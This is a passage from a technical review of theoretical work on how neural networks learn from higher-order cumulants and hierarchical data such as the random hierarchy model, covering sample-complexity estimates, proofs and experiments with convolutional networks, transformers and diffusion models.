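Even d² examples is a lot for images, yet networks start using the higher cumulants of CIFAR10 within about the first hundred steps. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) traced this discrepancy to the assumption that the latent variables are independent.

In their model, one class is again standard Gaussian noise. The other has a shifted mean, extra variance along a direction **u**, and a non-Gaussian signal along a second direction **v** that has no extra variance. For each example of this class, a Gaussian latent variable λ sets the displacement along **u**, and a second latent variable ν = ±1 sets the signal along **v**. When λ and ν were independent, a two-layer network learned the mean, then the covariance, then the higher cumulants, with long plateaus in between. The same network had no plateaus when trained on CIFAR10. Setting ν to the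 sign of λ removed the plateaus from the artificial task.

Bardone and Goldt explain the difference with a single neuron that sees each example once, leaving out the shift in the mean. Let α_u and α_v be the overlaps of its weight vector with **u** and **v**. Early in training they follow, approximately,

dα_u/dt = 2Aα_u + Bα_v,

dα_v/dt = Bα_u + 4Cα_v³ − 2Aα_u²α_v.

A and C are positive constants, and B is positive if λ and ν are positively correlated and zero if they are independent. Both overlaps start at about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. If B is zero, the only term that makes α_v grow is proportional to α_v³, which starts at about 10⁻⁶. If B is positive, a term proportional to α_u also makes α_v grow, and α_u starts at about 10⁻² and increases as the neuron learns **u**.

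The neuron needs about d³ examples to find **v** when the latent variables are independent, and about d(log d)² when they are correlated and the learning rate is close to its best value. The d³ lower bound holds only for learning rates below about 1/d. At comparably small learning rates, correlation reduces the requirement to d², up to logarithmic factors. The proof also requires α_u and α_v to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. Wide networks did not have this problem in simulations, probably because some hidden units always start with matching signs.

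The speed-up comes from the correlation between λ and ν, not from tilting the two directions towards each other. This correlation also changes the covariance. In the simulations, it gives **u** and **v** a covariance of about 1.7, and the leading principal direction of the non-Gaussian class has an overlap of 0.29 with **v** instead of zero. To test whether the covariance alone explains the speed-up, Bardone and Goldt evaluated the trained networks on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The error on these inputs diverged from the error on the real task after about 10,000 steps with correlated latent variables, and after more than a million with independent ones. The covariance seems to help some hidden units start aligning with **v**, after which they learn from the higher cumulants.

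Many other models could produce a smooth learning curve like CIFAR10's, so it is still unknown whether photographs have latent variables correlated in this way.

### Many noisy copies of a few hidden bits

Learning from higher-order statistics can also be easy when the input is highly redundant. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Laurent Massoulié divide the d input values into N groups. Each group has a hidden bit, sᵢ = ±1, and each value in the group is that bit multiplied by its own independent noise. The label can be any fixed function of the N bits, and N does not grow with d.

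Suppose the label is the product of three bits. Given the label, each bit is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and any two bits are independent, so the classes have the same mean and covariance and first differ in their third-order cumulants. Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that the number of examples needs to grow only as (log d)² for this task. Each new input value here adds another noisy copy of a hidden bit, whereas the hidden direction of Székely and colleagues has the same signal strength however large d is. If a group has 100 values, each a copy of the bit with a 20% chance of being flipped, their average is about 0.6 or −0.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.08.

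The theorem requires every group to carry a fair share of the signal, and the total signal to grow in proportion to d. It covers a simplified algorithm that trains the first layer for one step and then only the second. The required width grows as 2ᴺ, so the method suits only a few hidden bits. In simulations with three bits and ordinary training of both layers, the number of examples needed hardly changed with d once d was large. That number rose steeply as the chance of a flip approached one half, where the copies carry no information.

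Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained a network to recognise three types of blood cell from gene activity, which tends to be correlated within groups of genes. The accuracy curves nearly coincided for all inputs of 200 genes or more. This fits the theory, but it is a weak test because the three cell types were already well separated and the added genes were the less variable ones.

### Local weights from sharp edges

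Higher cumulants can also affect the structure of the weights a network learns. Convolutional networks are built so that each unit sees only a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. Ingrosso and Goldt showed in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) that a fully connected network can learn similar weights from the data alone.

Their artificial images begin as Gaussian noise in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. A steep S-shaped function then pushes most values towards one of two extremes, which produces flat regions with sharp edges. The covariance of these images does not favour local weights, because when correlations depend only on distance, the principal directions are essentially waves that extend across the whole image. The higher cumulants contain the information about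 where the edges are.

Székely and colleagues measured this effect in networks that learned to tell the images from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. They defined locality as the sum of the fourth powers of a unit's weights, divided by the square of the sum of the squared weights. For 20 pixels, it is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 0.05 if the weight is spread evenly. With enough training examples, the main component of the measured fourth cumulant became concentrated on a few pixels. The first-layer weights also became local, with slightly fewer examples than the network needed to solve the task. A network whose first layer barely changed during training failed even with 20,000 examples.

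### Pools of regression tasks

Cumulants can matter for a collection of tasks as well as for inputs. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied models that receive a few input–output pairs from a linear rule and must predict the next output. The training rules come from a fixed pool, and the models are tested on new rules. They found that kernel regression first learns the average rule in the pool, then a general method close to ridge regression on the given pairs, and finally the individual rules, when its error on new rules rises again. The last stage depends on the pool's higher cumulants. When they removed these cumulants from a transformer's training pool without changing the number of rules, the transformer began to memorise the rules much later. A larger random pool is closer to Gaussian, which may be why earlier experiments found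 that more training tasks help models generalise to new ones.

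## How much labelled data does a deep network need to learn a hierarchy?

In Cornacchia and Massoulié's cluster-structured data, each hidden bit directly produces a group of input values. Language has more levels of structure than this. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a synthetic data model with many levels, and studied how many labelled examples a network needs to learn it. The number grows exponentially with input length for two-layer networks, but only as a power of input length for deep networks.

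### Generating an input from its label

The random hierarchy model is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace a symbol with a string of symbols, choosing at random when several rules apply. Five numbers describe it:

- n_c is the number of classes.
- L is the number of levels of rules.
- v is the number of symbols in the vocabulary at each level.
- m is the number of rules for each symbol.
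- s is the number of symbols that each rule produces.

Generation starts from the class label. One of the label's m rules replaces it with s symbols from the highest-level vocabulary, then a rule replaces each of those symbols with s symbols from the next vocabulary, and so on. After L rounds, the input has d = s^L symbols. The experimenter draws the rules at random once and uses them for the whole data set.

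Two symbols never share a string, so every input has only one possible class. There are v^s possible strings at each level and each of the v symbols has m of its own, so m can be at most v^(s−1). Cagnetta and colleagues use the term "synonyms" for the m strings that come from one symbol.

Here is a small grammar with two classes, two levels, and two rules per symbol. The hidden symbols are p, q and r, and the visible ones are x, y and z.

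| Symbol | Its two rules |
|---|---|
| Class A | p q, or r p |
| Class B | q q, or p r |
| p | x y, or z z |
| q | y x, or x x |
| r | z x, or y z |

Suppose the first random choice for class A is "r p". If r then becomes "y z" and p becomes "x y", the input is "y z x y". Generating it took three choices between two rules, so each class has 2³ = 8 possible inputs. In general, each class has m^((d−1)/(s−1)) inputs, because the exponent is the number of symbols that rules replace.

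The earlier explanations of why high-dimensional data can be easy to learn do not apply here. Changing one input symbol can change the label, so the label is not a smooth function of the input. The label also depends on all d symbols rather than on a few directions, and the inputs need not lie near a low-dimensional surface. If n_c = v and m = v^(s−1), the grammar produces all v^d possible inputs equally often, so the input symbols are independent and all the structure is in how the label depends on them.

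### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner who knew which strings were synonyms could replace each string with a single symbol, making the input s times shorter. Repeating this L times would give the label. The hidden symbols never appear in the training data, but the learner can find synonyms by counting how often each string occurs in each class. The exact frequencies for the small grammar are as follows.

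| Pair | Share of class A when the pair comes first | Share of class A when it comes second | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| x y, z z | 50% | 100% | p |
| y x, x x | 0% | 50% | q |
| z x, y z | 100% | 0% | r |

Synonyms have identical frequencies because the label influences the input only through the hidden symbol, and the choice between that symbol's rules does not depend on the label. A learner can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups without having seen the rules. Merging the pairs in each group reduces the 16 possible inputs to four two-symbol strings, and the learner can then find the class of each string with one more round of counting.

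In larger grammars these differences between classes are smaller, and a finite training set has to be large enough to reveal them. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the size by comparing a signal with sampling noise. Between a class label and a string of s input symbols at a given position, there are L choices among m rules, so there are m^L routes from the label to that position. The routes end in mv different strings, or m^L/(mv) routes per string on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about the square root of this average. The signal, measured relative to the average frequency, is therefore about

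(m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).

Among P training examples, about P/(n_c mv) belong to a given class and have a given string at that position. The relative error in this count is about

(P/(n_c mv))^(−1/2).

The two are equal when

P = n_c m^L.

For example, suppose n_c = v = m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3. Then 64 routes lead to 16 strings, an average of four per string, with a typical variation of two. With 256 training examples, each combination of class and string also occurs about four times, give or take two, so the signal is as large as the noise. This matches the formula, which gives n_c m^L = 4 × 64 = 256.

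Each additional level multiplies the required number of examples by m, because one more random choice weakens the connection between label and input. Each level also makes the input s times longer, so m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), where d is the input length. This is d² when m = 4 and s = 2. The next table compares the estimate with the number of distinct inputs for n_c = m = 4 and s = 2.

| Levels L | Input length d | n_c m^L | All possible inputs |
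|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 4.3 billion |

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives a single string, with a separate input for each possible string. In the first gradient step, a hidden unit's response to a string changes by a weighted sum over the classes. Each class contributes the difference between the string's frequency in that class and its average frequency across classes. Synonyms have the same frequencies, so with enough data the unit responds to them all in the same way.

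A learner that compares the frequencies in all the classes at once needs fewer examples, about √n_c m^L. Cagnetta and colleagues achieved this with an algorithm that alternates single gradient steps with explicit clustering of the strings. They left open whether ordinary training of the whole network can learn from as few examples.

### Experiments with deep and shallow networks

The experiments used wide networks that could fit every training example. For deep networks, Cagnetta and colleagues defined the sample complexity as the size of the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing.

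| Network | Examples needed | Value for n_c = m = 4, s = 2, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | a fixed fraction of all inputs | all inputs: 65,536 |
| Deep, convolutional | about n_c m^L | 256 |
| Deep, fully connected | about s^L n_c m^L | 2,048 |

The last column is calculated from the formulas, not measured. The two-layer networks were tested on grammars with L = s = 2, and even reducing the error to 70% of the guessing error took a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

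The deep convolutional networks had L + 1 layers, and each filter covered exactly the s symbols that a single rule produces. Their error stayed high until the training set reached about n_c m^L examples, then fell quickly. This formula held as Cagnetta and colleagues varied the number of rules, levels and classes, and the vocabulary size v made no difference. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture does not specify which symbols belong together, needed about 2^L times as many examples in experiments with s = 2. This factor equals the input length d, so their sample complexity is still a power of d.

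Deep networks had to learn features to solve the task. In the "lazy" training regime, where a very wide network's features hardly change, deep convolutional networks failed even when trained on nearly all possible inputs. On small training sets they performed as well as networks that learned features, because both could use correlations between strings and labels. But the lazy networks could not merge synonyms and build on the result, so their error never fell to zero.

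To check that successful networks merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every string in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's activity changed, divided by the change between two unrelated inputs. In convolutional networks, this ratio fell from near one to near zero in the second layer at about n_c m^L training examples, where the test error also fell. On a three-level grammar with n_c = m = v = 8, each higher layer also became insensitive to exchanges of synonyms one level further up. All these changes happened at the same training-set size, so the network did not need more data for each successive level.

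The formula also gives a rough estimate for real images. CIFAR10 has ten classes, so assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula predicts that a network needs between 1,250 and 33,750 examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found this comparable to what a ResNet-18 needs. However, the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and the range spans a factor of 27, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs resemble the model.

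### A proof that works one layer at a time

In January 2026, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from about m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. They train the network one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input:

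1. Take the first string of s symbols from each input and fit a ridge regression that predicts the label from this string alone.
2. Rescale the outputs so that they add up to one. For each string, the layer then gives approximately the probability of every class, so synonyms receive almost the same output.
3. Apply the layer to every string in the input and group its outputs s at a time. A fixed set of random features turns different groups into nearly perpendicular vectors.
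4. Fit the next layer to the label in the same way, and continue to the top.

In the small grammar, the first layer would turn "x y" and "z z" into (0.5, 0.5), "y x" and "x x" into (0, 1), and "z x" and "y z" into (1, 0). These vectors serve the same purpose as the names p, q and r, which the network never learns.

The number of examples needed depends on how far apart the probability vectors are. For non-synonymous strings l levels below the label, the vectors differ by about m^(−l/2), and averaging the sampling noise down to that size takes about m^l examples. With m = 4 and three levels, the layers need examples in the ratio 64 : 16 : 4 from bottom to top, so the bottom layer accounts for most of the total.

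Errors that could accumulate from layer to layer stay under control because the random features only have to distinguish well-separated groups of vectors. The accuracy required of a lower layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy wanted from the layer above it.

Ren and colleagues call the general principle shallow-to-deep chaining. It applies when three conditions hold:

- The label is correlated with the lower-level parts of the input, so the lower layers can learn before the higher ones have learned anything.
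- A lower layer that fits the label does not also overfit parts of the task that belong to higher layers.
- Fitting the label gives the lower layer features that the next layer can use.

These conditions are sufficient for this kind of training to succeed, but Ren and colleagues do not claim that they are necessary.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows s, that the rules are unambiguous, and that every symbol has the same number of equally likely rules. It also requires every permitted string to occur reasonably often and the probability vectors of non-synonyms to be far enough apart. Ren and colleagues proved that random rules satisfy the last requirement when m and v are proportional to log d, provided that all symbols are equally common in the first position of the strings.

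The proof describes how the number of examples grows, but it does not give useful numbers for small grammars. The bound includes the factors m^L and v²m²sL. When v = m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, these are 64 and 1,536, and their product, 98,304, already exceeds the 65,536 possible inputs. The proof covers only deep networks. The claim that shallow networks, by comparison, need on the order of m^(s^L) examples is still a conjecture, supported by experiments and heuristic arguments.

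### When the training data label every level

Also in January 2026, Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* proved a result for a much broader class of hierarchies. In this setting, each example has many yes-or-no labels. The simplest labels are simple functions of the input (signs of bounded-degree polynomials), and every other label is a simple function of simpler labels. For an image, the labels might progress from "dark region" to "wheel" to "car".

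Daniely proved that a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input, can learn all the labels when stochastic gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. The required number of examples and network size grow as powers of the number of inputs, the number of labels and the inverse of the permitted error. The algorithm receives the number of levels and limits on the polynomials, but not each label's level.

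These hierarchies can be far deeper than those in the random hierarchy model, where an input of length d has log d/log s levels. Computing some functions in Daniely's class requires a number of layers that grows as a power of the input size. According to Daniely, earlier models that networks provably learn needed at most logarithmic depth.

The extra depth requires much more supervision. Each training example must come with the correct value of every label, including those at the lowest levels. Ren and colleagues' network is given only the class label and has to learn the hidden symbols itself. Daniely notes that a real training example usually comes with just one of its positive labels.

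Daniely argues that such detailed labels could exist by modelling a human labeller's brain as a circuit of binary units, each depending on a few units in the previous layer. The circuit might compute a function as complicated as a cryptographic one, which would probably be impossible to learn from its final output alone. But the labeller can also answer simpler questions about the image, and the model represents each answer as a majority vote among k randomly chosen units from one layer. With d units per layer and N possible inputs, somewhat more than k²d log N such labels per layer make the whole task learnable with high probability. If k = 3, d = 100 and every combination of 100 binary inputs is possible, this is about 62,000 labels per layer, ignoring smaller factors. The result supports the idea that varied, detailed labels make deep hierarchies learnable, but it does not show that networks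 can find deep hierarchies without them.

### When depth does not help

Every positive result so far relies on some correlation between the label and low-level parts of the input, or on direct labels for those parts. Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations by choosing rules for which every string, at every level and position, occurs equally often in all classes. Convolutional networks with the right depth and filters then had an error close to that of random guessing even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs, particularly for vocabularies of more than two symbols.

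The simplest such grammar has two classes and two symbols. Class 0 becomes "0 0" or "1 1", class 1 becomes "0 1" or "1 0", and the hidden symbols follow the same rules. The label then indicates whether the input contains an odd number of ones. This is the parity problem, which gradient-based methods cannot learn efficiently. A string that leaves out any symbol of the input gives no information about the label, so counting cannot show which strings to merge.

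Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied how far this difficulty extends to other hierarchies. They considered functions of independent inputs in which each node of a tree combines its own separate group of inputs. Let Y be a noisy copy of an input X, in which each value stays the same with probability ρ and otherwise takes a fresh random value. For a function f of binary inputs with binary output, Li and Mossel proved that

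|correlation of f(X) and f(Y)| ≤ (1 − ε)ρ + ερ²,

where ε is the fraction of f's variance that no linear function can explain. The bound is below ρ whenever f is nonlinear, so each level of the tree reduces the correlation further. After many levels, the correlation is exponentially small in the depth.

For the majority of three ±1 values, ε is 1/4 and the exact correlation is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. Ten levels of majorities, in a tree with 59,049 inputs, reduce a correlation of 0.9 to 0.17. If each node multiplies its three inputs instead, ε is 1 and three levels reduce the same correlation to 0.06.

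Functions with more than two output values need a stricter condition. Li and Mossel give an example in which each node computes a majority and also passes on one of its input values. Every node is nonlinear, but the final output remains correlated with a single input however deep the tree is. They exclude such cases by requiring that no function of a node's output be too close to a sum of functions that each depend on only one of the node's inputs.

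A function this sensitive to noise has little correlation with any low-degree polynomial. Li and Mossel used this to derive lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data. Suppose a hierarchical function depends on an unknown selection of n^(1/3) out of n binary inputs, its depth grows as log n, and the labels need not follow it exactly. Then the resources these algorithms need to learn it grow faster than any power of n.

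The bounds are consistent with the successful experiments. In several of those experiments, the grammar produced every possible input equally often, so the inputs were independent, as Li and Mossel assume. But their bound for gradient descent with added noise, on fully connected networks with binary inputs, grows exponentially with the hierarchy's depth, which is logarithmic in the input length. For ordinary nonlinear functions such as majorities, the bound is therefore a power of the input length, as m^L is. It grows faster than any power only when every node's output is uncorrelated with each of its inputs, as in parity. Ren and colleagues' theorem is also consistent with the bounds because, as Li and Mossel note, it concerns dependent inputs, in a regime where information about the label survives the random choices down the tree.

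### Features that can move

In the original model, every rule produces s symbols in fixed positions, whereas an object in a photograph can shift or stretch slightly without becoming something else. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added this property by inserting blank symbols. Each informative symbol sits at a random position in a block with s₀ blanks, and each blank produces only blanks at the next level. The input is (s(s₀ + 1))^L symbols long, but only s^L of them carry information. The label does not change when informative symbols move within their blocks, and these moves are a discrete counterpart of a small smooth deformation.

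Blanks make learning harder, by an amount that depends on the architecture. For convolutional networks, Tomasini and Wyart measured a sample complexity proportional to

(s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L.

They also tested locally connected networks, which have the same local filters but learn separate weights at each position. Those networks needed about

s^(L/2) (s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L

examples. With one blank per informative symbol, the factor that depends on s₀ is 4 for convolutional networks at any depth, but rises from 8 at three levels to 64 at six levels for locally connected ones. Sharing weights therefore matters more in deeper hierarchies. A second version of the model, in which symbols could occupy any positions in a patch as long as their order stayed the same, gave the same sample complexities.

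For a fixed input length, though, blanks can reduce the number of examples that locally connected networks need. With s = 2, an input of 64 symbols could come from a six-level grammar with no blanks or a three-level grammar with one blank per informative symbol. If m = 4 in both, the formula gives about 23 times fewer examples for the grammar with blanks, because having fewer levels reduces the number of examples by more than the uncertain positions increase it.

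The sparse model also reproduces a pattern in real image classifiers. On CIFAR10, networks whose outputs change less under small smooth deformations tend to have lower test error, both across architectures and as the training set grows. In the sparse model, networks become insensitive to such deformations and to exchanges of synonyms at the same training-set size. Shifted copies of a string come from the same hidden symbol, so they have the same correlation with the label, and the network can merge them as it merges synonyms. This explains how low error and insensitivity to deformations can occur together without one causing the other.

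### Sentences of varying length

In language, phrases vary in length, so a learner first has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) allows each symbol to produce two or three symbols. With three levels, a sentence can have from 8 to 27 symbols, and many different trees can produce sentences of the same length.

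Varying lengths also make the grammar ambiguous, even though no two rules produce the same string. For example, "a b c" might come from one three-symbol rule, or from a two-symbol rule that produces "a b" followed by another rule whose string starts with "c". If the grammar uses a quarter of all possible pairs, there is a 25% chance that some two-symbol rule produces "a b". The rest of the sentence resolves most of these ambiguities, but some sentences remain compatible with more than one class. This becomes more common as the grammar uses a larger fraction of the possible strings.

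Parley and colleagues extended the counting method to this setting. Their algorithm measures how strongly each pair and triple of neighbouring symbols correlates with the class, then groups those with the same correlations to infer the lowest level of rules. It applies these rules to every part of the sentence, keeping track of all possible hidden symbols, and repeats the process one level up. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. The number that deep convolutional networks and transformers needed followed the same predicted growth. This suggests that the networks learn from the same correlations, but does not prove that they use the same algorithm.

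Every word in these sentences is still the same number of levels below the class label, unlike in natural sentences. Rules of the same length are also equally likely in the experiments, although the theory does not depend on this. Equally likely rules produce a single sharp fall in error as the training set grows. Cagnetta and colleagues expected that making some rules much more common than others could spread learning over several training-set sizes.

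## How do models learn a grammar from unlabelled data?

Networks that learn a grammar from labelled sentences rely on correlations between the class and short strings of symbols. Language models train without class labels, by predicting one part of a text from another, so they can use only correlations between the symbols themselves. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated these correlations for the random hierarchy model and estimated how many sentences a network needs to learn the grammar from them.

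### What distance reveals

In their task, the network reads all but the last symbol of a sentence and predicts the last one. The correlation between two positions is based on the difference between the probability that a given pair of symbols occupies them and the product of the two symbols' separate probabilities at those positions. It is the root mean square of this difference over all pairs of symbols.

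Its size depends on how far up the tree the two positions have a common ancestor. If every rule produces two symbols, the last symbol has the same parent as its neighbour, the same grandparent as the symbols two and three places back, and the same great-grandparent as those four to seven places back. The correlation is constant within each of these ranges and drops from one range to the next. For a common ancestor ℓ levels above the text, Cagnetta and Wyart found

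correlation ≈ √[(1 − f)/(v³m^(2ℓ−1))].

As before, v is the vocabulary size, m is the number of rules per symbol and s is the number of symbols each rule produces. The grammar permits a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all possible s-symbol strings. Each extra level divides the correlation by m, because the path between the two positions passes through two more random choices of rule. If f = 1, all sequences are equally common and the correlation is zero, so raw text contains no information about the rules, although a model could still learn them from labels.

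With P training sentences, sampling noise in the measured correlation is about 1/√(v²P). The true correlation stands out once P exceeds

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f).

The table applies these formulas to a three-level grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, so f = 0.25. The last column is the average number of symbols that could still end the sentence when a predictor fully uses the context up to that distance.

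| Common ancestor | Distance from last symbol | Sentences needed | Possible last symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context used | – | – | 32 |
| Level 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| Level 2 | 2–3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| Level 3 | 4–7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

More training data therefore lengthens the context a network can use. With 100,000 sentences, correlations at distances of four or more cannot be distinguished from noise, so a network gains nothing from context that far back.

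A predictor that memorised whole contexts would need far more data, since this grammar produces 67 million different sentences. A network can avoid memorisation by merging synonyms, as networks trained on labels do. This is possible because synonyms, which are strings generated by the same hidden symbol, also have identical correlations with the last symbol.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar, and the test loss fell in steps near the predicted training-set sizes. When they shortened the context, the loss fell through only the first steps and then levelled off, so the later steps depended on more distant symbols.

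They also examined how the internal representations of convolutional networks respond to two kinds of change to a sentence. One replaced a hidden symbol. The other kept the symbol but chose a new rule for it, which altered the visible text below it. Near the predicted training-set sizes, representations in higher layers became insensitive to the choice of rule but remained sensitive to the hidden symbol, so they encode the symbol and discard the wording used to express it. The experiment does not show that the network's prediction depends on this encoding, because it altered the input and not the representation.

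Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the link between training data and usable context also holds for real text. In the text of Shakespeare's plays, split into single characters, correlations fall with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls with training-set size P as P^(−1/2), so the longest measurable distance grows as P^(1/2.8), and doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. They trained transformers on passages of different lengths and found that, as predicted, the loss for each length stopped improving at a training-set size proportional to the length to the power 2.8. They found a similar match on Wikipedia articles. The prediction requires only that correlations decay with distance, whatever the cause, so its success is not evidence that text has a tree structure.

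### Why convolutional networks need fewer sentences

A grammar uses the same rules everywhere in a sentence, so a model could learn a rule where the correlations are strongest and apply it at all other positions. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that convolutional networks benefit from this repetition but transformers do not.

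To recover the hidden symbols at level ℓ, a learner needs correlations between the last symbol and strings whose common ancestor with it is one level higher. A learner that treats each position separately therefore needs about v m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f) sentences. A learner that reuses the rules can identify the lower-level hidden symbols throughout the sentence early on. It then correlates the last symbol with these hidden symbols instead of the visible text, which shortens the path through the tree and reduces the requirement to about v m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f) sentences. Both estimates are for v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, a grammar that the experiments also used.

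| Level of hidden symbols | Each position separately | Rules reused everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The loss of four-layer transformers fell at the rate the first formula predicts, while the loss of four-layer convolutional networks fell at the faster rate the second predicts. Changing the optimiser did not change the transformers' rate. Cagnetta and colleagues then tested locally connected networks, which learn separate weights at each position. Their loss fell as fast as the convolutional networks' for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformers' rate. Weight sharing is therefore the main reason for the difference. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position, but they add learned position vectors and attend to the whole sentence, so they can process the same string differently at different positions.

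The comparison favours convolutional networks, because their filters covered exactly the symbols that one rule produces. Real phrases vary in length, and attention may handle them better than fixed filters do.

### Diffusion models learn rules from the bottom up

Diffusion models can learn a grammar too. For text, the noise they learn to remove can be randomly replaced symbols. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025), Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues trained convolutional diffusion models on sentences from the random hierarchy model. They generated 1,024 sentences from each trained model and checked what fraction obeyed the rules at each level.

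The models learned the lowest-level rules first and needed more data for each higher level. Rules at level ℓ took about m^(ℓ+1) training sentences, and learning all L levels took about m^(L+1). That total is m times as many as networks need when they learn from labels, but it still grows only as a power of the sentence length.

The estimate again compares a signal with sampling noise. Once the model has learned the lower levels, it can correlate a visible symbol with strings of hidden symbols. At level ℓ these correlations have a size of about (v³m^(ℓ+2))^(−1/2), and the noise is about (v²mP)^(−1/2). The two are equal when

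P = v m^(ℓ+1).

Learning the highest level of rules then takes as many sentences as a convolutional network needs to predict the last symbol. In two-level grammars, a simple algorithm that clustered strings by their correlations needed a number of examples that grew with m in the same way. This agreement suggests that diffusion models use the same correlations, but two different methods could have the same sample complexity.

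A model trained on an intermediate amount of data produces sentences that are correct over short stretches but not as a whole. Favero and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They trained a text diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After 10⁸ tokens, its output was mostly unrelated words. After 10⁹, short runs of words made sense but sentences did not, and after 10¹⁰ the coherent stretches were longer. Correlations between tokens in the generated text also extended over greater distances as training went on.

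For images, they compared generated pictures with real ones at different layers of a trained image classifier. The difference between the two sets disappeared first in the early layers, which respond to local detail, and then in successively deeper layers. In both experiments, the models learned local structure before global structure, as the theory predicts. But this order could also arise in data without a hierarchy, because long-distance correlations are weaker and take more data to detect.

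### Adding noise and removing it again

A more specific test of hierarchy adds a controlled amount of noise to a real image and lets a trained diffusion model remove it. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) applied this test to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Small amounts of noise changed only details. At about half of the full noising time, the class of the image changed abruptly, but the new object kept some details of the original, as when a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

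To measure this, they passed the original and new images through a trained classifier and compared the activity in each layer. As noise increased, the similarity declined smoothly in the early layers but dropped sharply in the final layer. At noise levels beyond this drop, the activity for the original and new images was most similar in the early layers.

The random hierarchy model reproduces this pattern. When the rules are known, an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the exact probability of every hidden symbol by passing probabilities up and down the tree. Let p be the probability that the algorithm gives to the correct symbol at one level, based on the noisy symbols below it. Averaged over random grammars, the probability one level higher is approximately

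p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)].

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, applying the formula level by level moves p towards 1 if it starts above 0.29, and towards 1/32, the value for a random guess, if it starts lower. A slight increase in noise can therefore make the class at the top unrecoverable. The formula is applied only a few times to reach the bottom levels, so their probabilities change smoothly with the noise.

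This sharp transition exists only if sf is below 1. When one symbol in a string of s symbols is wrong, the altered string is still grammatical with probability f. Otherwise, the neighbouring symbols reveal the error. Small errors therefore multiply by about sf from one level to the next, so they shrink only under this condition.

In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) derived a second prediction, about which symbols change together. A change in one high-level hidden symbol alters a whole block of text, and such changes are most common near the noise level where the class is lost. They measured block size by dividing the sum of the correlations between changes at all pairs of positions by the sum of the variances. In a nine-level grammar with the same v, m and s, this measure peaked when about 74% of the probability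 for each visible symbol was spread evenly over the vocabulary, compared with 73% from the formula above.

Real data have a similar peak. On 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, a text diffusion model produced the largest blocks of changed tokens when about 60% of the tokens were masked. At that level, changes were correlated over seven or eight tokens. For photographs divided into 49 patches, the peak came at 60–70% of the full noising time, which was also when the class changed.

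Long-range correlations alone do not produce such a peak. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the procedure with a Gaussian random field, a random image whose pixels are correlated over long distances but have no hidden hierarchy. The range over which changes were correlated kept growing until the noise reached its maximum.

With this control, the noising experiments provide stronger evidence for hierarchy in real data than the order in which diffusion models learn does. But the agreement is qualitative, and the control rules out only one Gaussian model, so other explanations without a tree remain possible. The measurements also depend on trained diffusion models and image encoders, which have flaws. The blocks of words do not identify the hidden variables behind them, and Sclocchi and colleagues left open whether the blocks match grammatical phrases.

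### Predicting internal representations instead of tokens

Methods that predict visible symbols need more data for each higher level of the grammar because the hidden symbols there are further from the text. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart showed in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (May 2026) that a network can avoid this increase by predicting its own internal representations. Two nearby hidden symbols on the same level are as strongly correlated near the top of the tree as two nearby visible symbols are at the bottom. Once a learner has recovered one level, it can use that level as both input and target to learn the next.

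They proved the result for an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. For each string of s symbols, record how often each symbol occurs in a neighbouring string with the same grandparent.
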